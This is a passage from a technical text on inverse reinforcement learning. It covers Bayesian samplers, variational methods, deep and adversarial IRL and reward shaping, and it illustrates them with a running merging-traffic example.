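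One remedy is to infer the noise along with the reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a prior on β and sample it jointly with the reward. In the merging example, fixing the weight on progress at 1 sets the scale of the reward, so the encounters carry some information about β. If β is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2 at first, the probability of w = 2 after all ten encounters is 0.46. The most probable combination is w = 2 with β = 0.5, which describes cautious but erratic drivers.

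Even one β per driver may be too simple, because a driver may watch the car in front closely and pay little attention to the cyclist alongside. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own rationality value. When the robot asks a person to demonstrate again with attention to one feature, the method gives that feature a high rationality value in the new demonstrations and the other features a low one. A careless first demonstration then counts less as evidence that the person does not care about that feature.

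### Sampling rewards with PolicyWalk

With two hypotheses, the posterior takes a few lines of arithmetic. With a separate unknown reward for each of 100 states, even ten possible values per state would give 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the candidates that visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

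1. Pick a random reward R from a grid with spacing δ, and compute its optimal policy π.
2. Propose a neighbouring point on the grid, R′, at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy π under R′.
4. If some action now beats the one that π takes, π is no longer optimal. Improve it until no action beats it, starting from π.
5. Move to R′ with probability min(1, P(R′ | D) / P(R | D)). Otherwise stay at R.
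6. Return to step 2. After many rounds, average the rewards visited.

Step 5 uses only the ratio of two posteriors, so P(D) cancels, which avoids a sum over every possible reward. In the merging example, a walk between the two hypotheses would always accept a move from w = 2 to w = 1 and accept the reverse move 52% of the time. In the long run, it would spend 34% of its time at w = 2, which matches the posterior probability of w = 2.

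Steps 3 and 4 save computation because neighbouring rewards usually have the same optimal policy or very similar ones. A few rounds of improvement are therefore enough, and the algorithm rarely has to plan from scratch.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, under a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows only with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They argue that this is harmless because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards. Under Boltzmann rationality, however, shrinking every reward has the same effect as lowering β, so the proof in effect assumes that the demonstrator becomes less reliable, and so less informative, as the number of states grows. The proof also treats the denominator of the likelihood as a constant, although it changes with the reward. In the merging example,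 yielding earns 1 whatever the value of w, so a yield is informative only because the denominator depends on w.

### Choosing one reward or one policy from the posterior

A planner usually needs a single reward. An obvious candidate is the most probable one, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's linear programme from 2000 returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known.

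Taking logarithms shows where the correspondence comes from:

log P(R | D) = log P(D | R) + log P(R) + constant

The logarithm of a Laplace prior is a negative multiple of Σ |R(s)|, the programme's penalty on non-zero rewards. The likelihood is higher for rewards that make the demonstrated actions clearly better than the alternatives, and so is the programme's gap term. Ramachandran and Amir omit the proof, and the match is only approximate if the likelihood is the full Boltzmann formula. As the gap widens, the gap term keeps rising in proportion, while the Boltzmann log-likelihood levels off. If all ten drivers had yielded, the Boltzmann posterior would have peaked at a finite w, whereas the programme's estimate can rise to the engineer's cap.

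Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea by allowing a different likelihood for each method. In their scheme, methods that seem to avoid a prior assume one implicitly. Maximum entropy IRL is a MAP estimate under a uniform prior, and maximum-margin planning without its loss term is a MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior.

Ramachandran and Amir's other theorem concerns the choice of policy. Suppose a machine follows policy π while the true reward is R. Its loss is the value it gives up by not following the best policy for R:

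loss = V*(s; R) − Vπ(s; R)

The machine does not know R, so it should minimise the expected loss over the posterior. The first term does not depend on π, which leaves the task of maximising the expected value of π. For a fixed policy, value is a linear function of the reward, as Ng and Russell's formula V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R shows. The average of a linear function is the function of the average, so

E[ Vπ(s; R) ] = Vπ(s; E[R])

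The best policy is therefore the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. An engineer can average the sampled rewards and solve one ordinary planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir state the result for any norm that combines the losses across starting states, but they prove it one state at a time. Their proof covers the loss from a given state and the sum over states, but not measures such as the expected size of the largest loss.

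The theorem also does not account for how widely the outcomes are spread. Suppose the posterior in the merging example gives w = 0.5 a probability of 90% and w = 5 a probability of 10%. The mean is w = 0.95, under which holding speed earns 1.05 and yielding earns 1, so holding is the best policy on average. But if w is 5, holding earns −3. Holding therefore gains an average of 0.05 over yielding, with a 10% chance of a result four units worse. A planner that optimised conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share of cases, would yield.

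Choi and Kim object to the posterior mean for a different reason. It averages over many rewards that are inconsistent with the demonstrations, so it can fall outside the feasible reward set. In their example, five states form a chain. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero between, and the demonstrator always takes the first action, which is optimal. Even with a prior centred on the true reward, the best policy for the posterior mean takes the wrong action in the leftmost state, while the MAP estimate reproduces the demonstrated policy in every state.

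The example is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the lowest loss on average if the prior and the noise model are right. Choi and Kim's demonstrator never errs, while the Boltzmann likelihood allows for errors and so gives some probability to rewards under which the demonstrations are mistaken. But an engineer who has one demonstrator and does not know the right β may reasonably care more about cases like this example than about the average. In a simulated car race, a demonstrator who liked speed took about 20 steps to reach the goal, the MAP policy took 25 and the policy for the posterior mean took 33.

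### The cost of planning for every candidate

In tasks longer than a single merging choice, computing the likelihood of each candidate reward requires solving a planning problem to find its optimal Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as the most serious of three obstacles to using the 2007 method on realistic tasks. The other two are that the method assumes a finite set of states and, in practice, relies on rewards that are linear in hand-picked features. When planning requires training a neural network, solving one planning problem can take hours, and a sampler may need to solve thousands.

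Searching only for the MAP estimate takes the least computation. Choi and Kim use gradient ascent on the posterior, which is differentiable at almost every reward. For each policy the search visits, they store the inequalities that define its feasible reward set. If the next reward satisfies a stored set of inequalities, its optimal policy is already known and the algorithm can skip planning. This made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast. The search can stop at a local maximum, and it returns one reward with no indication of how uncertain that reward is.

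Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simplify the rewards instead. Their method divides the demonstrations into groups and explains each group by a subgoal, a reward that is positive in one state and zero elsewhere. It considers only states that the demonstrator visited, so it can solve one planning problem per state in advance and then sample without planning again. The method suits errands with a sequence of destinations better than merging, where drivers weigh several considerations at once.

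A Gaussian process deals with the restriction to linear rewards. It is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Closeness to another car, for instance, may hardly matter at 30 metres and matter enormously at two, a pattern that a single weight on distance cannot express. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, model the reward as an unknown function of the features, with the covariance between the rewards of two states given by

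k(x, x′) = c · exp( −½ Σ λᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

where x and x′ are the feature values of the two states and c sets the overall variance. The algorithm learns the relevance λᵢ of each feature. If λᵢ is near zero, the feature has almost no effect on the reward. If it is large, a small difference in the feature can mean a very different reward.

Levine and colleagues tested the method on grids of coloured objects, where a cell was good if it was near objects of two particular colours and bad if it was near only the first. No weighted sum of distances can represent this rule. With 16 or more demonstrations, the policies for the inferred rewards did as well as those for the true reward, and adding irrelevant colours reduced performance only slightly. The method inverts a matrix with one row per reference state, which takes a lot of computation on large problems, so it uses a subset of states as references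 and interpolates between them. It takes its likelihood from maximum entropy IRL and keeps only the most probable reward values, so it still returns a single reward.

### Working backwards from Q-values

Computing Q-values from rewards is expensive, but the reverse is cheap, because it only requires rearranging the definition of the Q-value:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. This is the inverse Bellman equation. If Q*(s, a) is 5, the action always leads to a state whose best Q-value is 4, and γ is 0.9, then the reward must be 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. No planning is necessary.

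Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this equation in a sampler called ValueWalk. PolicyWalk proposes a reward and solves for its Q-values. ValueWalk proposes a complete set of Q-values, computes the likelihood from them directly, deduces the rewards and looks up their prior probability. In matrix form, R = (I − γP̄)Q, where P̄ gives the probability of moving from one state-action pair to the next when the agent follows the best action under Q. The prior on rewards implies a prior on Q-values:

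p(Q) = p_R( (I − γP̄)Q ) × det(I − γP̄)

The determinant corrects for how the conversion stretches or squeezes regions of the space. In practice, leaving it out made little difference to the samples.

Each step is now simple enough to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant but plausible candidates. On a grid with 144 states, Bajgar and colleagues measured 0.77 seconds per effectively independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for PolicyWalk. PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took 18 seconds, so the sampler explains part of the gain, and working in Q-values explains the remaining factor of about 24.

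ValueWalk also handles continuous states by sampling the parameters of a function that computes Q-values. It still took between 2 and 19 hours on each of three small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Its main advantage is that, with enough computing time, the samples come from the true posterior whatever its shape, so researchers can use them to check faster methods.

### Fitting the posterior instead of sampling it

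Variational inference is the usual faster method. It approximates the posterior with a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, whose parameters are adjusted to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to IRL in their algorithm AVRIL. They wanted to learn from records of intensive care, where nobody can test a policy on patients.

AVRIL trains two neural networks together. The first gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, which define a distribution q. The second gives a single set of Q-values. The training objective, to be maximised, adds up over the recorded transitions:

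log P(a | s) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ log q( Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) )

The first term favours Q-values that make the demonstrated actions probable under the Boltzmann formula. On its own, it would amount to behaviour cloning. The second term keeps the rewards near the prior using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The third term links the networks by requiring the reward implied by the Q-values to be probable under q. AVRIL does not solve a planning problem inside the loop, and it converges in one to five minutes on the control tasks that take ValueWalk hours.

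AVRIL ties its whole posterior to a single estimate of the Q-values, even though each reward has its own Q-values and often its own optimal policy. The posterior is therefore too narrow, as comparisons with ValueWalk confirm. Its width also depends heavily on the tuning parameter λ. If λ is too small, the posterior reverts to the prior, and if it is too large, the posterior shrinks to nearly a single reward. Because the variance partly reflects how λ was set, it is an imperfect measure of safety.

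### QVIRL: a joint distribution over Q-values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its algorithm, QVIRL, uses variational inference, as AVRIL does, but fits a distribution over Q-values and deduces the distribution over rewards from it.

A neural network takes a state-action pair and produces a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and an embedding e, a short list of numbers that represents the pair. The Q-values of any collection of pairs have a joint Gaussian distribution with covariances

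Cov(Qᵢ, Qⱼ) = σᵢ σⱼ k(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where k is close to 1 for similar embeddings and close to 0 for dissimilar ones. The covariances are necessary because errors in Q-values tend to occur together. Adding a constant to every Q-value in a state leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged, so demonstrations may reveal that yielding is worth two units more than pushing while saying little about what either is worth. Q-values along a route are also linked, since each contains the value of the next state.

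To obtain rewards, QVIRL puts these uncertain Q-values into the inverse Bellman equation. The equation contains a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. Exact formulas give the mean and variance of the larger of two Gaussian variables. The algorithm applies them to the Q-values of the first two actions, treats the result as Gaussian, applies them again to that result and the third action's Q-value, and so on through the list.

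Suppose the next state offers two actions whose Q-values are independent, each with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The larger of the two Q-values has a mean of about 4.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Its mean is above 4 because either Q-value could be the larger. If Q*(s, a) has a mean of 5 and γ is 0.9, the mean reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4.56 ≈ 0.9. A simpler approximation uses only the action with the highest mean, which gives 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. This approximation is accurate where one action is clearly best but overestimates the reward where the choice is close.

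With the maximum approximated, the reward is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables and so is Gaussian itself. If there is one possible next state, with value V, the variance of the reward is

Var(R) = Var(Q) − 2γ Cov(Q, V) + γ² Var(V)

If Q*(s, a) in the example has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with V, the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.6. Ignoring the correlation would give about 1.25.

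The likelihood needs an approximation as well, because the Boltzmann formula now has uncertain inputs. QVIRL divides each difference between mean Q-values by a factor that grows with the uncertainty of that difference:

P(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ exp( −β(μₐ − μ_b) / √(1 + 3β²v_b/π²) )

The sum runs over all actions b, including a itself, and v_b is the variance of the difference between the Q-values of a and b. Uncertainty about the Q-values moves the predicted probabilities closer to equal. For example, with two actions, β = 1 and a difference of 2 in their mean Q-values, the better action has a probability of 88% if the Q-values are certain and 83% if v_b is 2.

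Training minimises

L = −Σ log P(a | s) + KL( q(R) ‖ P(R) )

The first term of QVIRL's loss penalises Q-values that make the demonstrated actions improbable. The second penalises a reward distribution q(R) that departs from the prior without support from the demonstrations. A standard variational objective averages the log-probability over the uncertain Q-values, whereas QVIRL takes the logarithm of the averaged probability. The loss therefore lacks the usual guarantee of bounding the probability of the data, and the evidence for the resulting posterior comes from tests against ValueWalk.

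For a small set of states, QVIRL can compute the second term over every state-action pair, and Bayes' theorem determines the balance between the terms. For continuous states, it estimates the second term from batches of transitions and needs an extra weight, which reintroduces a tuning parameter. The batches should include transitions from outside the demonstrations, because otherwise the algorithm has no training signal in states the demonstrator never visited, where uncertainty estimates matter most. These approximations let QVIRL run on much larger problems than earlier Bayesian methods, including a motorway simulator and two Atari games learned from raw pixels.

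QVIRL still takes β as given. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues generated demonstrations on small grids with four values of β, from nearly random to nearly optimal, and trained the algorithm assuming each value in turn. With few demonstrations, it predicted the best action more reliably when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one. With more demonstrations, the correct value mattered more, but a slight underestimate was still safer than an overestimate. The merging example has the same asymmetry. Assuming β = 2 made it nearly certain after one push that drivers are not cautious, while assuming β = 0.5 left both hypotheses open.

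## Learning rewards with neural networks

A weighted sum of features can only express preferences about things an engineer listed, whereas a neural network can compute the reward from the raw state. For example, it might learn that distance to another car matters far more at motorway speed than in a car park, even though nobody defined a feature combining distance and speed. AVRIL and QVIRL use networks in this way, but they built on earlier methods, most of them from 2015 to 2021, that return a single reward or none.

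Replacing the feature list with a neural network has drawbacks. An engineer can check the sign of a linear reward's weight on collisions, but a network's thousands of weights mean nothing individually. The log-likelihood can also have local maxima, so training may settle on a poor solution. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only rewards that a fixed list of features can express. A flexible network can assign almost any reward to states far from the demonstrations, such as near-collisions, which are rare in careful drivers' demonstrations.

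### Passing the gradient through a network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the 2008 maximum entropy method but replace its weighted sum with a network. The network takes a description of a state and returns a reward r(s) that depends on the network's weights θ. Training maximises

log P(D | r) + log P(θ)

The first term is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The second is a prior that keeps the weights small, so the result is a MAP estimate. The chain rule splits the gradient of the first term into two factors:

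gradient = Σ (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) × ∂r(s)/∂θ, with the sum over states

Here μ_D(s) is how often the demonstrators visited state s, and E[μ(s)] is how often the model expects them to. The training loop is:

1. Run the network on every state to obtain its reward.
2. Solve the MDP for those rewards, using the softened values of maximum causal entropy.
3. Follow the resulting policy forward to compute the expected visits.
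4. Subtract these from the demonstrators' visits, pass the difference back through the network as an error signal, and update θ.
5. Return to step 1.

The merging example shows that this generalises the linear method. At w = 0, the differences between the recorded and predicted frequencies are +0.51 for Yield, +0.06 for Hold and −0.57 for Push. Raising w by one unit changes the three rewards by 0, −1 and −3. Multiplying each difference by the corresponding reward change and adding the results gives 1.64, the same gradient as before. A network would use the same differences but could change the rewards in more complicated ways.

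Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on the grids of coloured objects that Levine and colleagues had used for Gaussian processes. The network needed more demonstrations to do as well as the Gaussian process. On a second grid, the reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells around the agent were blue and negative if exactly five were. The network did much better on this grid, because a Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar rewards, and changing one cell could change the reward's sign.

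A convolutional network, which computes each output from a small patch of its input, can also learn spatial features. When Wulfmeier and colleagues supplied only the positions of the objects, such a network approached the performance it had achieved with ideal hand-made features, though it again needed more demonstrations. The network outputs a map with one reward per cell. Reversing the signs gives a cost map that an ordinary path planner can search. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) uses this design to dock a vessel. One block of convolutional layers extracts features, and another combines them with the vessel's motion to produce the reward map.

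Engineers can display a cost map and check whether it assigns a high cost to the quay wall, and they can also give the planner hard limits that are separate from the map. A static map is less suitable for traffic, where the cost of a position depends on which cars will be there when the vehicle arrives.

The network replaces only the reward formula. Each update still requires knowing the transition probabilities and solving the whole MDP, so the method is no better than its predecessor at handling the 100 million states of the four-car example.

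### Estimating the normalising constant from samples

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, avoid solving the MDP for every update. They write the maximum entropy model in terms of a cost c, computed by a network:

P(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

The difficulty lies in the normalising constant Z, which adds up exp(−c) over every possible trajectory. Guided cost learning estimates it from M sampled trajectories and minimises

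average cost of the demonstrations + log Ẑ, where Ẑ = (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)

The sum runs over the samples, and q(τ) is the probability that the sampler produces trajectory τ. Dividing by q(τ) corrects for the sampler producing some trajectories more often than others.

A good choice of q makes the estimate much more reliable. In the merging example at w = 1.34, the exponentiated rewards of Yield, Hold and Push are 2.72, 1.93 and 0.36, so Z is 5.01. If q is uniform over the three actions, a single sample gives an estimate of 8.15, 5.80 or 1.08. These average to the correct value, but an estimate from a few samples could be well off. If q matches the model's probabilities of 54%, 39% and 7%, every sample gives exactly 5.01.

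The ideal sampler therefore follows the distribution that the algorithm is trying to learn. As *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) points out, this is also the distribution of the demonstrations if the cost is correct. Guided cost learning improves the sampler and the cost together:

1. Run the current controller and add its trajectories to a pool of samples.
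2. Update the cost network on batches of demonstrations and samples.
3. Improve the controller under the new cost, keeping its choices varied and limiting how far it changes.
4. Return to step 1.

The batches of samples must also include some demonstrations. Otherwise, the network can keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without raising the estimate of Z, and the objective falls without limit. Finn and colleagues also penalise costs that change abruptly along a trajectory or rise as a demonstration proceeds. The second penalty suits a robot reaching for a target better than it suits driving, where a driver may give up progress to let someone in.

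The researchers tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed robot, using 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot placed a plate in a rack. Their hand-written cost function for this task had produced movements so aggressive that a plate cracked. With guided cost learning, the robot succeeded every time. In the other task, the robot poured almonds into a cup whose position it had to find by camera. The controller learned alongside the cost function succeeded in 84.7% of trials with new cup positions. When the robot learned a new controller from the finished cost function, it succeeded in only 34%.

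Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex skills the learned cost function tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can discard it and keep the controller. This works for imitation but doesn't help an engineer who wants a reward for planning or prediction in new situations. With this method, a car would also have to try out poor trajectories in a simulator. DriveIRL, a planner for automated cars, scores only a limited set of candidate trajectories, which avoids estimating the normalising constant Z over all possible ones.

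### Matching behaviour without a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, question why anyone who only wants to imitate a demonstrator should infer a cost at all. Their method, GAIL, compares occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted number of times it is expected to visit each state and take each action there:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), with the sum over time steps t

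Every feature expectation is a weighted sum of occupancy values, so a policy that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure also matches every possible feature expectation. Ho and Ermon prove that maximum causal entropy IRL with an unrestricted cost function, followed by reinforcement learning, produces a policy that matches this measure exactly. The costs are only the multipliers that enforce the match, like the weights w in the maximum entropy derivation. GAIL therefore tries to match the occupancy measures directly.

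An exact match to a few recordings would forbid every action that happens not to appear in them. GAIL instead trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, while the learner tries to make them indistinguishable:

minimise over π, maximise over D: E_demo[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

D(s, a) is the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the demonstrator, and H is the causal entropy of the policy. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round.) The loop is:

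1. Run the current policy in a simulator and record what it does.
2. Update D to separate these records from the demonstrations.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − D) as its reward.
4. Return to step 1.

This looks like IRL, with D supplying the reward, but the reward disappears if training succeeds. For a fixed policy, the part of the objective that depends on D(s, a) is

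ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)

where ρ_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and ρ_π is the learner's. Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), and therefore

D*(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

When the learner matches the demonstrator, the two measures are equal and the optimal discriminator D* is ½ everywhere. Every action then earns the same reward, −log ½ ≈ 0.69. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so D* is as uninformative as the all-zero reward.

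Stopping training early does not help. In the merging example, the recorded drivers yielded 60% of the time, held 30% and pushed 10%. The table shows the reward from the best discriminator at three possible points in training on this example.

| Learner's current choices (Yield / Hold / Push) | Reward for Yield | Reward for Hold | Reward for Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
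| 90% / 5% / 5% | 0.51 | 1.95 | 1.10 |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the second row, the learner yields too often, so the reward for pushing is about twice the reward for yielding. This is useful feedback for the learner, but an engineer who saved the discriminator at that moment would have a reward that favours aggressive driving. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify GAIL as IRL because GAIL does not recover the reward.

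GAIL imitates well. On nine simulated control tasks, its policies almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, and they matched the demonstrator on the hardest task, a walking humanoid. Behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance on the humanoid, though it needed less data than GAIL on a simple reaching task. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL needs about as much interaction with the environment as it took to train the demonstrator from the true reward. For driving, that interaction requires a simulator in which other drivers react realistically. Building one requires a model of driver behaviour, which may be what an engineer is using IRL to understand.

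### Separating the reward from its surroundings

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changes the form of the discriminator so that a reward survives training. In its simplest version,

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

where a network computes f, and π(a | s) is the learner's own probability of choosing the action. At the optimum, D is still ½. That now requires exp f to equal π, which by then equals the demonstrator's policy, so

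f*(s, a) = log π_E(a | s)

For the merging drivers, this gives −0.51 for Yield, −1.20 for Hold and −2.30 for Push. The ranking is right, but the numbers contain no information beyond how often drivers chose each action. Rawat and Rust call log π a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly.

In a longer task, log π is the advantage of an action, which is its softened Q-value minus the value of the state. The advantage depends on where the action led in the environment of the demonstrations. If f were learned from drivers on a dry road, it would favour braking at the point where they brake. On ice, a car with f as its objective would still earn the most by braking at that point, which is too late.

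Fu and colleagues therefore divide f into two parts, each computed by its own network:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is meant to hold the reward. The other two terms are a form of reward shaping, an adjustment that does not change the optimal policy. Over a whole trajectory, the adjustments add up to

(γh(s₁) − h(s₀)) + γ(γh(s₂) − h(s₁)) + … = −h(s₀)

Everything after the starting state cancels, so the total is the same whatever the agent does. If each action has a certain result and the true reward r depends only on the state, the advantage has the same form:

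log π_E(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Training can then fit f with g equal to r and h equal to V, each up to a constant. The engineer keeps g and discards h. The training loop is the same as GAIL's, except that the discriminator also receives the next state and the policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. The learner therefore maximises f plus an entropy bonus.

The proof that g recovers the true reward requires all of the following:

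- The true reward depends only on the state, and g receives only the state as input.
- Each action in a given state always leads to the same next state.
- The transitions connect all the states in a particular sense. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from some third state, and a chain of such links must join every pair of states. An environment where the agent must alternate between two separate groups of states fails this condition.
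- The demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model, and training reaches the optimum.

According to the page *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* in the documentation of the imitation software library, the demonstrator must be stochastic. If some action had probability zero, f would have to be minus infinity for that action.

Merging traffic fails the second condition, because the same action can have different results depending on whether the other driver brakes, so f is only a noisy estimate of the advantage, based on the one outcome that occurred. The first condition is easier to meet. Harsh braking is unpleasant in itself, but an engineer can include the car's acceleration in the state. The unknown constant can also matter, but only if trips differ in length. If a collision ends the trip, adding a large enough negative constant to every reward makes crashing early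 the best plan.

In simulation, a state-only reward transferred to altered environments better than the alternatives did, but restricting the reward to states can reduce performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running robot, unrestricted AIRL scored 1,840, slightly above the demonstrator's 1,811, while the state-only version scored 892. The econirl software package's page on *AIRL* describes the method's claim to recover a clean reward as narrow.

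Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 remedy for rewards that depend on actions. In a study of people who read serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of zero. This known value determines h, so g can depend on the action. Driving has no obvious equivalent, since stopping should carry a small penalty in a car park and a large one in a motorway lane.

### Learning Q-values and reading off the reward

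GAIL and AIRL train two opposing networks, which can be unstable. *IQ-Learn* (2021) replaces them with a single network that computes softened Q-values, as in maximum causal entropy. These determine the policy, and rearranging their definition gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

ValueWalk and QVIRL later used the same rearrangement with a maximum in place of the log-sum-exp. For a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one set of softened Q-values, so the algorithm can search over Q-values instead of rewards. It maximises

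E_demo[ φ(Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]) ] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The expression inside φ is the reward for a demonstrated action, and s₀ is a starting state. The function φ, for example φ(x) = x − x²/4, limits how much the objective gains from large rewards. Each round of training takes a batch of recorded transitions, computes this objective and adjusts the Q-network to increase it. When there are only a few possible actions, the policy can be computed directly from the Q-values, so training needs no discriminator or inner round of reinforcement learning. The method can also run on recordings alone.

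The choice of φ matters because the method becomes behaviour cloning if φ(x) = x. The values of successive states then cancel along each trajectory, leaving the average of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the demonstrations, which is the average log-probability of the demonstrated actions.

The reward remains ambiguous, as it was for AIRL. Adding any number h(s) to all the Q-values in state s leaves the policy unchanged but adds h(s) − γE[h(s′)] to the reward. IQ-Learn selects one of these rewards because φ penalises large values, a criterion unrelated to what the demonstrator wanted. The selected reward can therefore explain the recorded behaviour and still lead to a bad policy when the transitions change.

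| Method | What it returns | Is a simulator needed? | Does it report uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep maximum entropy | A reward for each state | No, but it needs the transition probabilities | No |
| Guided cost learning | A cost and a controller | Yes, or a real robot | No |
| GAIL | A policy | Yes | No |
| AIRL | A policy and a reward, separated from shaping if the conditions hold | Yes | No |
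| IQ-Learn | Q-values, which give a policy and a reward | No, though it can use one | No |

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

GAIL has led to the most follow-up methods. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey that concentrates on work since 2020, covers many variations on it. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation among several interacting agents, still includes GAIL's occupancy-measure matching as background. IRL proper is a smaller field, with five of the 31 papers in the 2025 survey's main list. The four most recent of these, from 2022 to 2024, all train on fixed data, whereas six of the seven adversarial methods require interaction with an environment. Training on fixed data suits driving because recordings are plentiful and realistic simulators are scarce.

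Newer estimators from economics also avoid simulators. Rawat and Rust describe one from 2025, by Adusumilli and Eckardt, that learns from observed transitions without modelling their probabilities. In its basic version, the reward is linear in known features. The biggest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips.

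Some researchers now combine networks with named features. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) start from features such as a robot's distance from a stove and train a small network to adjust each one to its context, so that distance stops mattering when the stove is cold. A simple reward function then weights each adjusted feature by how much the person cares about it. Both parts are trained on people's comparisons between pairs of situations instead of demonstrations. With simulated users, the method needed about a tenth as many comparisons as a network that learned its own features across many tasks. A person can also inspect each adjusted feature separately, which restores some of the legibility lost in the earlier methods.

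According to Gammelli and colleagues, robotics is moving towards models that map sensor readings directly to actions, though engineers often combine them with conventional components. Such a model need not contain a separate reward that an engineer could inspect or give to another planner. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025) report in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* that, on the road, developers mostly confine learned methods to higher-level decisions, such as which manoeuvre to make, and use conventional planning underneath as a safety layer. A badly inferred reward can still make a car merge at the wrong moment, but the safety layer limits how it carries out the merge.

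## What theory says behaviour can reveal

With unlimited recordings of merging traffic, an observer would know exactly how often drivers take each action in every state they visit, but many reward functions would still fit that behaviour. Some differences between these functions never affect what a planner chooses, while others affect it only when the road changes.

### Rewards that produce the same choices

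Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known difference of this kind, potential-based shaping, in 1999. Let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a, and let Φ be any function that gives a number to each state. Shaping replaces the reward R₁ with

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives an advance on reaching a state and pays it back on leaving. AIRL's discriminator contains a term of this form, with h in place of Φ. The extra rewards along a trajectory cancel as they did there, leaving only −Φ(s₀) once discounting has shrunk the last term to zero. Averaging over trajectories gives, for every policy π,

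V₂π(s) = V₁π(s) − Φ(s)

Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy under R₁ is also the best under R₂. It also lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by Φ(s), so the choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent do not change either. If a trip ends, Φ must be zero in its final state.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant and dividing β by the same constant also leaves every choice unchanged, which is why the merging example fixes β at 1. The table illustrates this by doubling the merging rewards at w = 1.34 and halving β.

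| | Yield | Hold | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.66 | −1.02 |
| Doubled reward | 2 | 1.32 | −2.04 |
| β × reward, with β = 1 for the first row or ½ for the second | 1 | 0.66 | −1.02 |
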